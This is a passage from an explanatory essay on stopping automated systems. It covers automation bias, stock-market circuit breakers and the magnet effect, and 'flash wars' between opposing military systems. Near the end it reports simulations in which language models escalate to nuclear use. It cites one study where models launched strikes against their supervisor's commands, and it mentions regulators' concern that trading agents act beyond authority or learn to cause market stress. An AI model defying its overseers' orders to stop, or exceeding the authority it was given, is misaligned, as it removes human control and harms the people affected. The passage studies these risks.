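In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that warning people about automation bias during training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. They also found that pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. This second finding is discouraging for the Navy, which hopes sailors will provide "forceful backup" by speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of such backup among the causes of the Gettysburg accident. The carrier group had trained in it and passed its certification.

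Letting people experience the machine's failures may work better than telling them about bias. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner and colleagues gave some of their 24 participants a few wrong computer diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had practised against generic threats, and the British summary criticised their training for neglecting false alarms. After the Vincennes, Fogarty suggested live missile exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners and send civilian codes, so a crew could fail by firing as well as by holding fire.

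General knowledge of AI seems to offer less protection. The physicians in the 2025 trial had 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically, but the planted errors still misled them. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short course could move people from distrust to overconfidence.

### Displays that show doubt

A display can also show operators how far to trust a computer's advice. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors deal with ice on a simulated aircraft, with advice from a computer. Some knew only how reliable the computer was overall, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. Those who saw the changing confidence stalled less often and were quicker to abandon a response that wasn't working.

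Officials proposed several display changes after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Fogarty wanted the option of showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested a simple indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the displays and test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

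Better displays would not have helped an officer who ignored the correct number in front of them. They also depend on the equipment detecting its own faults. A Gettysburg display that showed 90 per cent confidence while the identification system was broken would have been worse than one with no figure. A warning that the system had stopped identifying friendly aircraft would have been more useful. The War Zone reports that the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis, including the identification problem, which also affected other ships.

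### Safer default modes

The Defense Science Board's main remedy for Patriot was a procedure that gives operators more control over the system's major actions. The board based this on the numbers from Iraq, where friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. How much human approval would help depends on how good the operators are.

In the earlier example, the system labelled nine real missiles correctly and misclassified four aircraft. If operators rejected 35 per cent of wrong labels, the rate at which students in the 1999 experiment rejected wrong advice, and also held fire against 10 per cent of real missiles, they would on average save 1.4 aircraft and let 0.9 missiles through. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what the missiles would hit. If operators caught 80 per cent of the wrong labels, they would save 3.2 aircraft and let through the same number of missiles. Much of a safer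 mode's value therefore comes from the training and displays that go with it.

The F/A-18 case also shows how easily people can undo a safe default. Standby prevented automatic fire until someone ordered "ready" without accounting for what automatic mode would do next. A design that required a separate, deliberate step to permit automatic fire would have been harder to override by accident.

### Rehearsed halts

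The evidence that rehearsing a halt helps is the weakest, because it comes mainly from cases where people hadn't rehearsed enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its carrier group. One official told investigators that the group had practiced at sea for two days, with no time to repeat the parts that went wrong. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives, but the public accounts include no results showing whether crews now stop a mistaken engagement sooner.

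Knight is the clearest case for deciding in advance when to stop. Its technicians tried to find the fault while the router kept trading, and their guess made the problem worse. The SEC faulted the firm for not telling them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule to disconnect the router whenever the account for unmatched trades passed its $2 million limit would have let them act before they understood the cause. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second, so at that average rate it would have passed the limit in less than a second, faster than anyone could react. But if the losses grew evenly, someone who took a minute to disconnect the router would have kept them to about $10 million.

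## Whether automatic halts calm a market or make it worse

An automatic halt can stop trading within milliseconds, long before Knight Capital's staff could have found the fault, but a fast halt isn't always useful. It helps if buyers come back while trading is stopped, but does harm if traders see it coming and hurry to sell first. Exchanges record every trade, so researchers have more evidence on this than on military halts, but they still disagree about what it shows.

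### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) includes their findings. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, then studied every trade that day in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500.

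At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program was set to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 900. If fast traders then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 20,000, the target would rise to 1,800, even though no new buyers wanted to hold the contracts.

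Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which buy and sell all day but hold very little. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was selling. Shortly before the futures market paused, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. According to the CFTC and the SEC, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in about the last 14 seconds before the pause, but on balance bought only about 200.

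Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the previous three days, with no change in the statistical relationship between price changes and their buying and selling. The market could collapse even if each program followed its instructions, unlike at Knight, where a broken program did the damage. A kill switch triggered by a malfunction in a firm's software would probably not have helped.

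By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day. According to a submission published by the SEC, the price fell 12.75 points in the last half-second before the pause. It fell the final 6 points in five milliseconds, as about 400 contracts' worth of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price reaches a set level, went through. CME's software then paused the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction set a new price. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

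### Whether the pause caused the recovery

The exchange, CME Group (2010), was certain that the pause led to the rally by letting traders supply the missing orders. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also had some evidence. Its comparison of futures with shares showed the two falling almost together until the pause, when the E-mini stopped falling and shares kept going down. The fund's program also kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were already rising, so the seller giving up can't explain the recovery.

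The timing and the comparison with shares make it likely that the pause helped, though one crash can't rule out that buyers would have arrived anyway because prices were so low. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider an investment, so the pause probably worked mainly by giving other programs time to place orders.

The pause in E-mini trading didn't stabilize the rest of the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. Many came from ordinary investors' stop orders, which kept triggering sales after the E-mini had started to recover. Some trades took place at a penny a share because dealers who had to quote a price at all times had left placeholder bids that they never expected anyone to accept. Individual shares had no pause like the E-mini's, so exchanges introduced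 the price bands they now use.

### Too many pauses at once

Those bands worked poorly on the morning of 24 August 2015. After a sell-off in China, American shares opened sharply lower and many were slow to start trading. The exchanges paused trading more than 1,000 times in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

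Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, much as traders kept futures prices in line with share prices before the 1987 crash. To do that, they need to know what the shares are worth. Suppose a fund is worth $100 and the exchanges pause shares that make up 30 per cent of it. If those shares might reopen anywhere between their old price and 20 per cent lower, the fund is worth between $94 and $100. A cautious dealer bids less than $94. A few bids like that can push the fund out of its own price band, so that it pauses too. Dealers in other funds then lose a price they were relying on.

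The SEC's staff also said that investors' market orders, which accept any available price, added to the selling. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that the staff faulted opening procedures as well as the trading rules. NYSE Arca, which listed most of the funds, limited how far the price could move in a reopening auction. A fund could therefore reopen with many sell orders still unmatched, immediately fall below its price band and pause again.

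In 2017 regulators approved the widening auction ranges that exchanges use today. The change left the bands in place but revised the process for resuming trading, which had caused much of the trouble.

### China's four-day experiment

China adopted a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall would close the market for the day. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, describe what followed. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 per cent, then reached the 7 per cent limit seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both limits again, and the market closed for the day 30 minutes after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

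Anyone still holding shares when trading resumed had a strong reason to sell immediately, because they knew a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise prices, delayed their adjustment to news and contributed to volatility. Individual investors dominate trading in China, and they may be more inclined to rush to sell than the institutions that dominate elsewhere.

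A milder version had occurred in the United States during its first market-wide halt, on 27 October 1997. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after half an hour, but by 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, which closed the market early. The market stabilized the next day.

### March 2020

As the COVID-19 pandemic spread, American markets halted on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time at the 7 per cent limit. These were the first market-wide halts since 1997. The index did not reach the 13 per cent limit on any of the four days, although it fell by about a third from its peak over the whole episode.

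Kodres's *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* quotes the New York exchange's view that prices stayed near the 7 per cent mark for most of the rest of the day on three of the four days. The exception was 16 March, when prices fell much further in the afternoon. That description is generous for 12 March, when the index closed 9.5 per cent down. Kodres also found that prices fell faster as they neared the limit, and concluded that the halts slowed the decline but probably also drew prices towards the limit.

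The industry was more positive. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, published research that it said showed the halts were effective, and the trading firm Optiver, in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, credited them with making the market more stable. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, disagreed. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen said the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the limit. In that case, the market was probably reacting to terrible news in an orderly way and did not need the halts.

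### The magnet effect

When traders expect a halt, they sell early because they fear being unable to sell later. Their selling lowers prices, which brings the halt sooner or triggers one that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

In a 1994 model, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described how the prospect of a halt can make investors sell sooner. Some investors have to sell a certain amount by the end of the day, and they prefer to spread it out because large orders push the price down. Suppose a fund has to sell 10 million shares, and selling 5 million lowers the price by 3 per cent. If it sells half in the morning, new buyers can bring the price back up before it sells the rest in the afternoon. But if trading halts after a 5 per cent fall, the fund may worry that other selling will close the market at midday and leave it with 5 million unsold shares. So it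 sells all 10 million in the morning, which lowers the price by 6 per cent and triggers the halt.

Chen and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen without anybody having a deadline. Their model works as follows:

1. Optimists and pessimists value the same shares differently, and optimists borrow money to buy more of them.
2. While the market is open, the price is an average of the two valuations, weighted by how much wealth each group has.
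3. Once the market closes, optimists can't sell shares to repay their loans if bad news arrives. They therefore have to get rid of their debt before it closes.
4. Only pessimists are left to buy the shares the optimists sell, so at the moment of the halt the price has to fall to the pessimists' valuation.
5. Optimists expect this and start selling earlier, which lowers the price and brings the halt closer.

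Suppose that optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90. If each group has half the wealth, the price is $95 and has to drop $5 at the halt, to the pessimists' $90. If pessimists have only a fifth of the wealth, the price is $98 and has to drop $8. The drop is larger when pessimists have less of the wealth, which surprised the researchers. A market in which almost everyone is confident and has borrowed to buy may therefore be the most vulnerable to its own circuit breaker.

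Chen and colleagues deliberately built their model without panic, overloaded computers or better-informed traders, and in its basic version the market doesn't reopen until the end of the day. A halt has little to fix in such a market, so the model can measure the harms of halts better than their benefits. Even there, a circuit breaker made very large daily price ranges less likely, though it made ordinary trading more volatile. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the later version, concluded that halts can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs.

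Halts tend to help in models where traders start with unequal information, because a pause lets them find out what others know. *Circuit breakers and market runs* examines a harder case for whoever sets the rule, in which some early sellers need cash now and others are only trying to sell before everyone else. The second kind of selling is wasteful, but a tight limit stops both, and a regulator watching the orders arrive can't reliably tell them apart.

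### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest limit at each moment and compared that with what prices did next. The results fit the magnet effect. As the market neared a limit, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more common than sharp rises, and trading volume grew. Volatility rose most steeply close to the limit.

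The effect in China may have been much larger. Chinese exchanges also limit how far each share can move in a day, and *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares that were rising towards their own ceilings while the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling grew six-fold when the index came within 3 per cent of the market-wide limit. Traders who wanted those shares had reason to hurry because either limit could stop them from buying. But few shares rose that far during a crash, so the six-fold figure comes from a small and unusual group.

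Kodres describes mixed results in studies from the late 1980s and 1990s, which mostly used futures prices. Simulations in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) supported a magnet effect.

The prospect of a halt does not always pull prices down to the threshold that triggers it. On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the S&P 500 closed down 6 per cent, one percentage point short of a halt. A strong magnet effect should have pulled it the rest of the way. This is only one day, but studies of halts can miss days like it, when prices came close to the threshold and stopped.

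### Why cause is hard to establish

Exchanges halt trading only on very bad days, so researchers can't isolate the effect of a halt by comparing those days with ordinary ones. They also can't run an experiment that halts trading on a random half of very bad days.

Tests of the magnet effect struggle to isolate the effect of the limit because volatility usually rises when prices fall, whether or not a limit is near. If the market is more volatile when it is down 6 per cent than when it is down 3 per cent, the reason may be the limit at 7 per cent or worse news. A better test would compare 6 per cent falls under the 7 per cent limit with 6 per cent falls under the 10 per cent limit that the United States used until 2013. Too few such falls have occurred for a firm answer. Rule changes also tend to follow changes in the market, so the two periods would differ in other ways.

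Recoveries after a halt are just as ambiguous, since prices often bounce after a very sharp fall. Suppose that the market would have steadied on half of these days anyway. A halt that had no effect at all would then seem to work on at least three days out of four with a probability of

*(4 + 1) / 16 ≈ 31 per cent*

The New York exchange's three good days in March 2020 are therefore weak evidence that the halts worked. The 2010 pause is somewhat better evidence, even though it is a single case, because shares were falling alongside the E-mini and had no pause, so the two can be compared.

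### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently had far more halts. On 6 November 2026 the Korea Exchange halted its main market for 20 minutes at 9:03 a.m., after the KOSPI index fell more than 8 per cent. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The index fell because investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres. The eighth halt, in July, also followed doubts about spending on AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Neither report attributes the falls to AI trading programs.

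Korea also has a weaker halt, the *sidecar*, which suspends only program trading for five minutes when futures prices move too far. It directly tests whether suspending automated trading alone is enough to calm a market. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports that the sidecar had tripped 43 times on the main market by the end of July, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis. Industry officials told Lee that shares had often kept falling until a full circuit breaker halted trading.

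On 15 October, a sidecar, which suspends program trading, and then a circuit breaker were triggered on the smaller KOSDAQ market, but the index still closed more than 7 per cent lower. The next day it rose so fast that the exchange suspended program trading again, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). In *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, Im (2026) had already reported growing doubts by September about whether sidecars still worked.

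These failures don't show that sidecars made the falls worse, since people were selling too and had reasons to. They do suggest that the limits no longer suit the market, because a limit designed for emergencies is triggered routinely when volatility doubles. If an index typically moves 2 per cent a day, a fall of 8 per cent is four times the usual move, and a bell curve predicts one about every 31,600 days. If the index typically moves 4 per cent a day, it predicts one every 44 days. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but large falls still become more common as volatility rises.

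### AI trading agents

Programs that learn their own strategies could strengthen the magnet effect. An AI agent could learn from past data that selling ahead of a halt is profitable, without being told to do it. If many firms used agents built on similar models, the agents might all learn this and sell together. In the formula from the 1987 crash, each 1 per cent fall triggers selling that lowers prices by a further *g* per cent. If the agents raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.75, an initial fall of 1 per cent would grow to 4 per cent in total instead of 2 per cent.

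In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund advised regulators and exchanges to adapt circuit breakers and collateral rules to sudden falls driven by AI trading. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report about AI agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. It suggested that firms consider human oversight, records of what agents do and limits on their actions.

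FINRA's suggestions would help most with a single agent that behaves badly, and less in a repeat of the 2010 flash crash. If twenty firms' agents start selling at the same moment, each firm may see its own agent staying within its limits and making money, and so have no reason to stop it. Only an exchange or a regulator can see all the orders and halt everybody, so the design of those halts matters more as AI agents spread.

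### What a good halt looks like

The clearest pattern concerns the gap between one limit and the next.

| Date | First limit | Next limit | Gap in percentage points | Time from reopening to the next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997, United States | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 | 24 minutes |
| 4 January 2016, China | 5% | 7% | 2 | 7 minutes |
| 7 January 2016, China | 5% | 7% | 2 | Less than 15 minutes |
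| March 2020, United States (four days) | 7% | 13% | 6 | Never reached |

The news was different each time, so the gap between the limits may not explain all of this. Still, traders plausibly fear a second halt less when it is six points away than when it is two. The first limit also needs to be wide enough. Chen advises basing it on how much the market normally moves, and would give China a wider band than the United States. Regulators who look only at data from before a halt existed will probably set the limit too tight, because Chen and colleagues found that the halt itself makes falls large enough to trigger it more likely.

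Linked markets need compatible rules, at night as well as during the day. In March 2020 the overnight limit on American stock-index futures was 5 per cent. Once futures had fallen that far, they could trade no lower, so investors had little idea where shares would open. CME widened the limit to 7 per cent that October. Optiver wants to go further by having overnight futures halt and then reopen, as they do in the daytime, and by coordinating futures and shares before the market opens. The firm trades both and would benefit from smoother markets, but the problem it describes is real.

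The way trading restarts may matter as much as when it stops. The pause that seems to have worked best, in 2010, ended with an auction that could find a new price, while the worst ones, in August 2015, often ended with auctions that failed to find one. Kodres thinks halts are worth keeping even if they never change anyone's mind about prices, because they give time to process trades and collect payments, and doubts about whether trades will go through can turn a fall into a panic.

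It might be better to stop using price as the trigger. Lera and colleagues found that the magnet effect weakened in their model when the halt depended on volatility instead. Chen proposes that regulators look for direct signs that trading has broken down. In May 2010 they would have seen buyers' orders shrink to less than 1 per cent of their earlier level, but in March 2020, on Chen's reading, they would have seen nothing alarming and left the market open. However, such signs are easier to fake. A trader who wanted a halt could cancel a large batch of orders to make the market look broken, whereas pushing the S&P 500 down 7 per cent would be extremely expensive.

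## Whether two opposing automated systems can be stopped

No authority above two opposing armies can halt both sides' systems at once, as a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone on it. If an automated system on one side starts firing at an automated system on the other, each army can switch off only its own, and each may have good reasons not to go first.

### Where the idea of a flash war comes from

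A *flash war* is an escalation between automated systems that is too fast for people to control. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), which made the comparison early with a photograph of traders after the crash, argues that people must make the decision to go to war.

Paul Scharre developed the idea in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by CNAS in 2016. Trading firms hide their algorithms from one another, so nobody can test beforehand how the programs will interact, and armies have even more reason for secrecy. By 2018, Scharre was using the term "flash war" in *Foreign Policy*.

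Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), described an imaginary flash war in the military journal *PRISM*. In their story, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific one morning in May 2024, and afterwards nobody is sure what caused it. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. "Flash war" can therefore mean that machines fire at each other before anyone can stop them, or that they speed up a crisis so much that leaders order the strikes themselves. Nobody has recorded a flash war of either kind.

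### How fast an exchange could grow

A toy model with invented numbers shows why people worry about the first kind. Two systems take turns to fire. Each reply is *r* times as strong as the shot it answers, and a reply comes every two seconds. If the first shot has a strength of 1, the strength after *n* replies is

*rⁿ*

Suppose that *r* is 1.2, so each reply is only 20% stronger than the shot it answers, and that people need 60 seconds to notice the exchange, decide that it should stop and carry out the halt. The systems send thirty replies in that time, and the last is about 237 times (1.2³⁰) as strong as the first shot.

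| Multiplier *r* | Strength after 10 seconds (5 replies) | Strength after 60 seconds (30 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 237 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | About 192,000 |

If the multiplier *r* is below 1, the exchange dies out on its own. At exactly 1, it continues at the same strength until somebody stops it or runs out of ammunition. Above 1, it grows, and even a small increase in *r* matters more than most improvements in the halt. With *r* at 1.2, cutting the halt time from 60 seconds to 30 reduces the final strength from 237 to about 15, but lowering *r* to 0.9 makes the exchange die out without a halt.

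If the two sides have different multipliers, *a* and *b*, each pair of replies multiplies the strength by *ab*, and the exchange dies out when *ab* is less than 1. An army facing a system with a multiplier of 1.2 could therefore end the exchange alone by answering each shot with less than 83 per cent of that shot's strength. If it answered with 70 per cent, the shots after a minute would be about 7 per cent as strong as the first. But an army can test only its own multiplier and has to guess its enemy's.

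A real exchange would soon depart from this model because each side has a limited supply of weapons. If one unit of strength were one missile and each side had 100 missiles, both would run out within about 40 seconds, before the halt took effect. The exchange would then stop growing, but each side would be deciding what to do next with its other forces.

The first shot could also be much larger than one missile. CNAS points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, but a fleet of weapons running the same software might. A person who approves each engagement slows the exchange and separates one mistake from the next. In the toy model, making each reply wait a minute for approval would cut the number of replies in the first minute from thirty to one.

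### The one-sided halt

If one army realises what is happening and switches its system off, the enemy's latest shots will already be on their way. After thirty replies, those shots may be far stronger than the ones that started the exchange, and the army that stops first may have to take them without firing back.

The enemy may also fail to recognise that the halt is deliberate, since a battery that has stopped firing could be out of ammunition, damaged or waiting for a better target. Even commanders who do recognise it may suspect a trick, and their machines may be worse than they are at interpreting the silence. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) predicts that machines will be poor at understanding the signals people use in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation.

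Whether to stop first depends on how likely the other side is to follow. In another invented example, carrying on would cost a state 100 units of harm. Stopping would cost 10 if the enemy then stopped too, and 130 if the enemy kept firing. If *q* is the chance that the enemy stops in response, stopping first is better when

*10q + 130(1 − q) < 100*

That gives a *q* of more than 25 per cent. If the state halts only its strikes and keeps its missile interceptors running, the loss from a one-sided halt might fall from 130 to 110. A 10 per cent chance that the enemy will also halt would then be enough.

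One side can therefore end the exchange by stopping if the enemy's system fires only in reply, the enemy didn't want the fight, and the side that stops can survive the last shots. The cap on automatic return fire described earlier worked for these reasons. If the enemy's system also fires in response to anything else, such as a radar switching on or a drone crossing a line, both sides must stop, because holding fire doesn't remove those triggers.

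Whether two opposing systems can be stopped also depends on what they do when they lose contact with their operators. CNAS describes a rule called *fail-dangerous*, which falls between fail-safe and fail-deadly. A drone under this rule attacks only targets that people have already approved, but may use limited, proportional force to defend itself. If two such drones each mistook the other's self-defence for an attack, each would respond with about as much force as it had received. The exchange wouldn't grow, but nothing in the rule would end it.

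Politics can make it even harder for one side to halt alone. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine leaders who show toughness in negotiations by programming stricter "red lines" into their drone fleets. One crossing triggers a counterattack that crosses a deeper line on the other side, and so on. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak to their own citizens. The scenario is fictional, but leaders face a similar incentive in ordinary crises, and one who had publicly boasted of an automatic response would find it particularly embarrassing to turn it off.

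### What a war game with people found

The most direct evidence comes from a war game that RAND ran with human players who commanded AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. The players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve to the other side.

That second finding suggests that an exchange could be hard to halt. If switching to automatic is a way to show determination, switching back may look like giving in. Switching to automatic also leaves people less time to correct a misunderstanding. The game shows that people can escalate in this way unintentionally, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would, because it was a single exploratory game whose designers chose how the imaginary machines behaved.

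### Simulations with language models

Researchers can repeat a game far more often if language models play it. Such games roughly test the multiplier, because they show whether a model answers force with more force or less. They don't test reaction time, since play waits for each player to finish its turn.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) says they found the models "significantly more aggressive". *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes a more cautious passage from the study, which says that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affect them significantly.

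Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early simulations, also in 2024, using five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation, and the researchers ran it ten times. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

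*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) then tested whether simple changes would make a model escalate less. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate readily because it had little safety training. They again ran each version ten times. With the ordinary settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero lowered the score by 48 per cent, and asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted lowered it by 57 per cent. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent.

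With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten runs to none. This is a good result for such a simple measure, though every version of the game still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. The study also didn't measure whether the countries met their other goals, so a calmer model may have achieved less of what its government would want.

In each run, all eight countries used the same model with the same instructions, so they all became more restrained together. A real army could change only its own prompt. The experiment is therefore evidence about a halt that everyone accepts, but it doesn't show what happens to the country that restrains itself first.

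### Restraint in Payne's nuclear crises

Payne comes closer to answering that question. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each turn, each model predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

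At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Its opponents came to treat escalation as safe. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, so that both sides were restrained, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished the game on the seventh.

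Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It won six of its eight games with a time limit, often by escalating sharply near the end. A commander who had seen only its open-ended games would have badly misjudged what it would do with a deadline.

Only three moves in the tournament reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one, and the other two came from a rule that simulated accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in another, and the rule escalated both to all-out nuclear war. The opponent saw only the result and couldn't tell that it was an accident.

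### What the rules and prompts contributed

Under Payne's rules, the side that chose the more forceful action each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that stopped while its opponent continued therefore lost territory automatically. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. At 10 per cent, a player who took ten such actions would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident.

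Touchent built a much simpler game in which launching a nuclear weapon was always the winning move. The model advised a country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate. In the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win, and there was no mention of civilians or ethics. Even when the country was already certain to win, GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in each language.

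In that situation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt, the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37 per cent. An army that tested a model in one language and used it in another could therefore get quite different advice from what it saw in testing.

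Models behave more cautiously when they are not trying to win a game. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models what a state should do in 76 imaginary crises, varying the country and the wording. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

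GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. A Payne game lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 26 per cent of games, but GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent. The opponents, deadlines and scoring probably explain much of the difference, though the studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, reordering the options each time, all five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A commander would have trouble predicting how an enemy's model will respond to a halt, even with an identical copy of it.

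A model may also ignore an order to stop. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which models in a simulation launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. The operator therefore cannot rely on instructions to halt a model and needs a way to cut its connection to the weapons.

### The sceptics' case

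Sceptics doubt that governments would ever connect such systems to decisions that could start a major war. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype about how military AI will affect deterrence. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the reasons for doubt in more detail but accepts that there is too little evidence to settle the question.

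Leaders dislike limiting their own options, particularly over nuclear weapons. Militaries want weapons that work and they can control, so they test new systems and are slow to trust them. War plans already allow for rapid defeat in a conventional war, so a fast conflict needn't push leaders into a nuclear decision they have never considered. Faster detection of an attack could even give them more time to think.

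Physical forces also move slowly compared with software. Horowitz points out that an attacker who locates an enemy's mobile missile launchers must still pass the information to its own forces and get weapons to the targets, and the launchers may have moved by then. A warship at 30 knots covers less than a kilometre in a minute. Moving an army takes days or weeks, and people can intervene at many points along the way.

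This is a strong argument against a flash war that runs from a border incident to a nuclear exchange without anyone deciding anything. It is weaker against a short exchange between weapons already in range, since they can fire back as soon as they detect a launch. Cyber weapons have almost no travel time. Such an exchange might last a minute and leave two governments with sunk ships and dead crews. Leaders would still make the next decision, but under public pressure and perhaps with a false idea of who started the exchange, much as in the *PRISM* story.

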